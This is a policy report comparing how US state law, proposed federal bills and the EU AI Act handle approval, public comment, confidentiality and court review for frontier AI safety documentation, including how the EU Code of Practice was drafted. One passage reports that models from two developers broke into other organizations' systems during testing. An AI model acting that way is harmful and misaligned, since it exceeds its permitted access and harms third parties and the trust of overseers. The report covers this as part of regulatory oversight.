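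Suppose California adopted the example statute and its agency published the sentence "The agency will ordinarily accept a safety case if the model solves no more than five of the 100 tasks." A federal agency could probably issue that sentence without comment. The California agency probably couldn't, because it would be announcing how it will decide cases for a whole class of applicants. The agency would first have to allow at least 45 days for comment, respond to every objection to the proposal and submit the result to the state's Office of Administrative Law. The ban could also affect SB 53, for example if the Office of Emergency Services published its own test for which incidents developers must report.

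Approving one model would still not require public comment. The court in *Tidewater* said that an interpretation an agency reaches while deciding a specific case isn't a regulation. California agencies can also designate a decision made after an evidentiary hearing as precedent, and the state's code expressly provides that this isn't rulemaking. The agency could therefore announce its limit of five tasks in a first decision and apply it to later developers, much as a federal agency could.

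New York is closer to federal law because it exempts explanatory policy statements that have no legal effect of their own. Illinois is closer to California because its definition of a rule includes general statements that interpret the law and has no general exception for guidance.

Outsiders may also find it easier to sue in state court, because the federal constitutional limits on standing don't apply there. California courts sometimes let a citizen without a special injury sue to make an agency perform a public duty. The worried citizen from the earlier example might therefore be able to challenge an underground regulation in California, but she would probably fail in New York, where courts usually require an injury that the general public doesn't share.

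### Would the states keep these powers?

The June discussion draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper thought this could apply to the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the preemption made it harmful overall.

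The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting duties on developers. The ban expressly covers any requirement concerning catastrophic risk that developers obtain a certificate or "other approval" before releasing a model. California could then no longer create its own approval process for safety cases, with or without public comment. Trahan's revised version would preempt only less stringent state laws, according to Lau and colleagues, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want to let states go further.

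The table compares the main texts. "No text" means that the sponsors had not published the wording when the cited reports appeared.

| Law or bill | Must a model get approval? | Who decides? | Where can the public comment? | What becomes public? | Who can go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No, unless the government has suspended it | Secretary of Commerce | On regulations | Frameworks, model reports, redacted assessments, final orders | The developer, and perhaps customers, over a final order |
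| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No, but it must undergo testing | Nobody; the Energy Department tests | No provision | No publication duty | No special provision, so the APA applies |
| Senate draft | Unclear; the government could block it | Not settled | No text | No text | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft | No, but a judge could halt it | Federal judge | No text | Developers' test findings | Commerce, against the developer |
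| SAFE AI Act outline | None announced | No text | No text | Unspecified safety information | No text |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody; the attorney general enforces | On state regulations | Frameworks and model reports | The attorney general, for penalties |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | No, certification is voluntary | Private certifiers | On state regulations | Depends on the final text | Injured people, against the developer |
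| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | No | Nobody; auditors enroll | Complaints about auditors | Information about auditors | No special provision |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody; a state office oversees developers | On state regulations | Frameworks and model reports | The attorney general, for penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Nobody; private auditors check developers | On state regulations | Safety frameworks | Depends on state law |

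## Does the EU AI Act open safety documentation to the public?

The EU AI Act keeps most safety documentation out of public view. It requires developers of the most capable models to document their safety work for regulators, but to publish only a summary of their training data. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have also promised to publish summaries of their safety documents in some circumstances. The Act does not include an approval decision for models, and the public has no right to comment on an individual model. EU food law is much more open, so lawmakers could have made the AI Act more open too.

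### Supervision without approval

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The EU Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it would almost certainly apply to the general-purpose assistant from the earlier example.

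The developer of such a model doesn't need permission to release it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects that argument, the extra duties apply, but the developer can still release the model. The AI Office, part of the Commission, then supervises the developer's compliance.

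### What developers write, and who reads it

Article 53 requires technical documentation, and Annex XI lists its contents. The developer must describe the model's design, training process, data and computing resources. For a systemic-risk model, it must also include its evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing. It provides this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents.

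Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against theft and hacking. The article sets no numerical limit on risk and doesn't specify what the written risk assessment should look like.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after wide consultation, fills in that detail. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. They send the AI Office two main documents:

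- The **safety and security framework** covers the whole company. A signatory must have it ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
- The **model report** covers one model and comes closest to a safety case. It must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

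In the model report, the developer of the example assistant would disclose that the model solved three of the 100 biosecurity tasks and explain why it considers that result acceptable. The AI Office normally gets the report by the day of release. The Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later if the developer supplies an interim report first. Millions of people may therefore be using a model while officials are still reading the argument that it is safe.

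Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way, but it hasn't promised to publish summaries of its safety documents.

### What becomes public

The public can expect to see three things:

- **The list of systemic-risk models.** The Commission must publish this list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It doesn't have to include any evidence about the models' safety.
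- **The training-content summary.** Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish one, using the AI Office's template. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it won't reveal whether the biosecurity tasks were too easy.
- **Summaries of the framework and model report.** Signatories promise to publish these "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The model summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards, and it doesn't need to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer.

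The third promise applies only if publication is necessary, and the developer makes the first judgement about that. It could argue that a public summary would add nothing because the AI Office can assess the risks from the full report. Outside researchers would reply that they sometimes find problems that officials miss. A biologist in France might learn more about the assistant from the report that California's SB 53 requires than from anything EU law makes the developer publish.

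### Article 78, clause by clause

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act apply the confidentiality rules in Article 78 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*) to documents that authorities obtain from model developers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 to 55, 78 to 94 and 101 unchanged.

**Paragraph 1** binds the Commission, national authorities, the private bodies that certify some AI products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts who test a model for the AI Office. They must keep information they obtain through this work confidential, particularly to protect trade secrets and source code, investigations and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. The protection for trade secrets doesn't apply in cases covered by Article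 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. Paragraph 1 doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own documents.

Paragraph 2 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. This reduces the damage from a leak, but an authority might have deleted a document by the time a researcher asks for it.

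Paragraph 3 mostly concerns AI used by police, border and asylum authorities, so it has little to do with a consumer assistant. In some cases, an authority that receives confidential information about these uses must consult both the authority that supplied it and the user of the system before disclosing it.

Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' rights to exchange information and issue warnings, so confidentiality wouldn't prevent the Commission from warning people that a model was dangerous.

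Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement, so those regulators could read a model report that EU residents can't.

Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the EU's law on access to documents, so it doesn't make every page of a model report secret. But outsiders have to request access, because the article doesn't list anything that authorities must publish.

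### Whom the Commission hears

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), test a model (Article 92), and require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

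The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings before fining it, and to allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can then see the Commission's file, with business secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents if they agree not to share them, an arrangement similar to a US protective order. Only the developer can choose these people, so a safety group couldn't send its own experts.

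The regulation gives one other group, companies that build products on a model, a right to be heard. They can complain to the AI Office, and the Commission must hear their views before closing a case that began with their complaint. The general public has no such right.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest. These measures can keep a model off the market, so they can have the same effect as refusing approval. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the measures or consult the public about them.

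The Commission did ask for comments on a draft of this regulation, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The industry group CCIA Europe requested "significant improvements" in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). So the EU, like a US agency following the APA, took comments on a general rule but doesn't have to take them on decisions about one company.

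Outsiders can still send information. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for anyone who suspects a breach, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. An outsider, such as a biologist, could also try to raise a concern with the AI Office's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts and can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. At least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex. Neither the panel nor the AI Office has to hold a hearing when an outsider raises a concern.

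Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include the assistant as a consumer product. Anyone can complain about such a system, and the office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, naming the companies. The office has no similar duty to publish decisions about the underlying model, which is odd because Article 55's duties on catastrophic risk apply to the model.

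### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August 2026, when it sent out two sets of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mondaq reports that one set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and that the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training-content summaries or taken part in informal talks with the office.

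The second set suggests that even the Act's one clear publication duty has worked poorly so far. The duty took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Without a list of the 30 companies, outsiders can't tell how many had missed their deadline.

The Commission didn't name the recipients. In October, Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

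Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development. How this disagreement is resolved could determine whether the public gets even a summary of what happens inside the labs.

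The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it declined to say which model versions it was discussing with developers. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its test results, though they would be valuable to outsiders, who currently depend mostly on the developers' accounts.

### Asking for a model report

Regulation 1049/2001 is the EU's equivalent of the Freedom of Information Act. EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, can request any document the Commission holds, including one it received from a company. They don't have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15.

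The law has two main groups of exceptions:

- The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm public security, defense, international relations or personal privacy. No public interest can override these exceptions.
- It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, legal proceedings, investigations or, in some cases, its own decision-making. But it must release the document anyway if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure".

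Suppose the French biologist requests the assistant's model report. The Commission would normally consult the developer first. It would surely withhold the answers that could help someone make a weapon, because releasing them would harm public security. The developer would probably claim that the test questions and the explanation of its safety margins are commercially sensitive. The biologist could reply that people need to know whether the tests were any good. But EU courts want specific reasons why disclosure is necessary, and a general appeal to transparency usually fails. The Commission must still release any passages that are not protected.

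Public access also depends on whether the Commission has opened a case against the developer. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, let the Commission presume that releasing documents from a cartel case would do harm, without examining each one, partly because competition law limits who can see the file. Regulation 2026/1755 has similar limits, so the Commission would probably claim the same presumption for documents in a case against a developer. The argument for a presumption is weaker for a model report that a developer submits routinely. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the court upheld the EU medicines agency's decision to release most of a report on a drug trial, because the company hadn't shown specifically how disclosure would harm it.

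No EU court seems to have ruled yet on access to a frontier model's safety documents. The nearest case is probably *Breyer v REA*, which concerned an EU-funded research project to build an AI lie detector for border checks. Patrick Breyer, a privacy campaigner, requested the project's documents in 2018. In 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that the agency in charge should have released more of them. But it held that the public's interest in debating this technology didn't outweigh the commercial interests of the companies involved while the project was still research. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

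The case for disclosure would be stronger for a released model used by millions of people than for a research project. But Breyer waited nearly five years for a final answer, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then. The biologist also couldn't use this law to get technical documentation that the AI Office had never requested, because the Commission wouldn't hold it.

### What EU food law does differently

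A company can't sell a genetically modified food in the EU without an authorization for that product. The application goes to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses the risks. Since March 2021, EFSA has had to publish the application and the supporting safety studies early in the process, except for confidential parts. It then asks the public whether other relevant data or studies exist. When EFSA publishes its opinion, anyone has 30 days to send comments to the Commission, which makes the final decision together with the EU's member countries.

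The company can keep only certain kinds of information secret, including manufacturing processes, business strategy and some genetic data, and it must show that disclosure could significantly harm it. Even a manufacturing process isn't confidential where it is relevant to the safety assessment. Publishing a study doesn't give competitors permission to use it for their own applications.

EU food law used to be less open. More than a million people signed a petition about the weedkiller glyphosate that called, among other things, for regulators to rely on published studies. In *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), the General Court overturned EFSA's refusal to release glyphosate studies, relying on a rule that presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment. Later that year, the EU passed the law that now requires EFSA to publish safety studies without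 waiting for a request.

The EU has also required some public reporting on risk assessments for products that don't need approval. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to publish reports on their risk assessments and audits, though they can remove confidential information. The AI Act of 2024 leaves publication of similar reports to a voluntary code. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 to require publication of decisions about AI systems, but not of model reports.

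One reason to treat AI models differently is that a detailed model report might help an attacker, while a study of modified maize is unlikely to. Another is that developers may tell the AI Office more if they trust it to keep their secrets. But these reasons support withholding only the dangerous details. The EU could adapt the food law's approach by listing the parts of a model report that can stay secret, much as the earlier table does for a safety case. Public comment would need a further change, because the AI Act, unlike food law, doesn't give people a pending decision to comment on. The AI Office could still invite comments on a model report soon after release, when it can order the developer to add safeguards.

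### The EU and the US compared

The table compares the AI Act with the US default, meaning the example statute that requires approval but mentions neither comments nor publication.

| Question | EU AI Act | US default |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer wait for approval? | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, under the example statute |
| Can the public comment on one model? | No right to comment | No right to comment, though the agency can invite comments |
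| Can the public comment on general rules? | The Commission consulted on its enforcement procedure | Yes, on most binding rules |
| What must the developer publish? | A training-content summary; Code signatories also promise conditional safety summaries | Nothing |
| Whom must the regulator hear? | The developer before a fine, and in some cases a company that complained | Nobody before it approves; it must normally give the developer notice and a chance to comply before revoking a license |
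| Who can request documents? | EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU | Anyone |
| Can the public interest override commercial secrecy? | Yes, if the requester gives specific reasons | FOIA has no such test for confidential commercial information |
| Can outsiders challenge a decision about a model in court? | Only if it affects them directly and individually | Only if they have standing |

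## How did the public take part in writing the EU Code of Practice?

Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers and civil society groups, could comment on three drafts of the Code of Practice before the final version appeared in July 2025. They had to apply in August 2024 for a place, and no one was required to respond to their comments. AI developers also had separate meetings with the drafters. The process settled what a signatory must put in its model report, but it gave the public no say on whether any particular report is convincing.

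### What the Code is for

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies. The European Commission says this does not create a "presumption of conformity", so it can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. The AI Office may also count a signature in the company's favour when monitoring it or setting a fine.

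A company can also sign only part of the Code, as xAI did when it signed just the safety and security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does this loses the benefits of signing for the chapters it leaves out.

Even companies that disliked the idea had a reason to help draft the Code. Article 56 let the Commission write binding common rules instead if the Code wasn't ready by August 2025 or wasn't good enough. The Commission could also give a finished code "general validity" across the EU by a formal legal act. The Digital Omnibus, in the version published by the Council of the EU (2026), removed the power to grant general validity. It also made the Commission responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, after considering the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member countries.

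### From consultation to final text

On July 30, 2024, the AI Office opened a public consultation and invited applications to help draft the code. The consultation was open to all stakeholders, ran until September 18 and drew almost 430 responses, but there was no draft yet for respondents to criticize. According to EU Reporter, people who wanted to work on the drafts had to apply by August 25, less than four weeks after the call opened and during the summer holidays. The AI Office then checked whether each applicant was eligible.

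The admitted participants formed a "plenary", which first met online on September 30. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the plenary split into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

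| Draft | Published | Comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 14, 2024 | November 28, 2024 | 14 days |
| Second | December 19, 2024 | January 15, 2025 | 27 days, including Christmas and New Year |
| Third | March 11, 2025 | March 30, 2025 | 19 days |

The three comment periods total 60 days, about as long as many US agencies allow for a single proposal. The Commission published each draft on its website but invited comments only from participants and observers.

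The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They also took questions at working-group meetings, polled participants and presented a summary to the plenary. With the third draft they published two sets of frequently asked questions and an explainer. These steps did not include a reply to each serious objection, so a participant whose suggestion was dropped might never have learned why.

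The Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025, but the chairs delivered the final Code on July 10, about three weeks before the duties on developers took effect. That version had no comment period. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final Code has ten, partly because the chairs merged several. On August 1 the Commission published an opinion that the Code was adequate, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board also approved the Code.

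### Complaints from both sides

Civil society groups objected most to the developers' separate access to the chairs. Developers of general-purpose models attended the plenary and could also meet the chairs at dedicated workshops in each drafting round. The first workshop took place in October 2024, and by March 2025 the Commission's timetable listed a fourth. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the Code.

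The groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the last stage of the drafting.

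The Commission replied that developers are the "main addressees" of the Code. It promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone in the plenary, and the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models. The Act also treats developers differently from other groups. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process".

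The Commission's answer is reasonable for the early rounds, since the chairs needed to know what developers could do. It is weaker for the last few months, because participants had no further draft to comment on after March 30. Before then, those who read the minutes of a meeting in January could respond in their comments on the third draft.

Companies complained that the Code demanded too much. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Another lobbying paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The chairs responded with shorter drafts and more allowance for company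 size, but Meta still refused to sign.

### What changed in the safety chapter

The most disputed change concerned which risks a developer has to assess. The second draft required every signatory to consider large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, which left four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

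Some lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the chairs were narrowing a law Parliament had already passed. The final Code partly reversed the narrowing by requiring signatories to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but only the original four risks are automatically on the list. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

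It's harder to establish who caused the original change. The campaign groups blame lobbying by the companies, which wanted a narrower Code. But there was also a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. Participants sent their comments through a platform set up for the process, not a public docket like the one NHTSA kept for Zoox, so outsiders can't easily match a change in the text to the people who asked for it.

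The other change concerned how often companies must check their own work. Industry lobbyists wanted to remove a requirement to report every six months on whether a company's safety framework was adequate and being followed. They argued that the requirement would take safety staff away from research to write redundant documents. They seem to have got about half of what they wanted. Under the final Code, a signatory reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. It must still update the model reports for its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed.

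They had less success when they objected to giving independent evaluators broad access to models. The final Code still generally requires independent evaluations, though a developer can skip them if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

### How this compares with notice and comment

Participation was more restricted than in the US. When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment on the text until the deadline without signing up in advance. The biologist from the earlier example could have answered the EU's consultation in September 2024, but she couldn't have submitted comments on the drafts if she had missed the August sign-up date. But participants in the EU process got three rounds of comment and could question the drafters directly, which section 553 of the APA doesn't guarantee.

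A US agency must also answer significant comments, and courts generally require its final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If commenters couldn't have anticipated the final rule, the agency has to invite comments again. Article 56 only requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for a code that takes "due account" of the needs and interests of everyone affected. It doesn't require replies to comments, or another comment period after a large change.

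The procedure for the Code was looser than US notice and comment partly because developers can decline to sign the Code, whereas a US rule adopted through notice and comment binds everyone it covers. The closest US equivalent is probably FDA guidance, which also goes through public comment but isn't binding. A company that departs from either the Code or FDA guidance has to persuade the regulator that its own approach complies with the law, so both can still shape what most of the industry does.

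The Code's process differs most from US rulemaking in court review. A person with standing can ask a US court to set a rule aside because the agency ignored a serious comment. EU courts review acts of EU institutions that are meant to have legal effects on others, whereas the Code is a voluntary text written by independent experts. Someone might challenge the Commission's decision that the Code is adequate, but the EU treaties exclude opinions from review, and an outsider would have to show that the decision affected them directly and individually. The campaign groups' complaint to the Ombudsman was probably their most realistic option, although the Ombudsman can only make recommendations.

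### What comments on a code can settle

Comments can improve the questions that every developer has to answer. Suppose the biologist had joined the plenary and argued that officials can't judge a test from its score alone. The final Code addresses this by requiring a model report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples will help the AI Office with every report it receives, including those on models nobody had planned in 2025.

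But she won't see the samples from the general-purpose assistant and has no right to comment on what they show. If the assistant solved only three of the 100 biosecurity tasks because the testers gave up early, the AI Office has to notice that itself. In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

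Under the Code, each signatory defines its own levels of risk and explains why it considers a model's risk acceptable, so the drafting didn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that developers "retain significant discretion" in interpreting and carrying out their duties under the Act. A thousand participants could discuss how a company should justify a risk figure such as one in ten million, but the company still proposes the figure, in a framework that the public may see only in summary.

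### Who interprets the Code now

The Commission doesn't seem to have published a revised Code by late November 2026. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage a review "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge, but it sets no date and doesn't specify how the public would take part. The Commission used a method similar to the Code's for a separate code on labeling AI-generated content, which six experts drafted with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*.

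Meanwhile, the AI Office is interpreting the existing Code in a taskforce with the companies that signed it. On July 17, 2026, the taskforce discussed clauses on "marginal risk", which concern how much risk a model adds to what already exists. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office held that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strong evidence. That reading could decide whether a developer may release a risky model because a competitor already has. The public learned of it 17 days after the meeting, when a report was published on August 3.

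The European Commission has also published advice on individual provisions. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) includes a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company.

Civil society has a more permanent place in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which met for the second time in November. Uuk reports that the forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and one from a Portuguese AI company. The AI Office briefed the members on its enforcement work. The forum could press for a revised Code or a more open taskforce, but its role is advisory and its members are appointed, so the biologist would have to persuade one of them to raise her concern.
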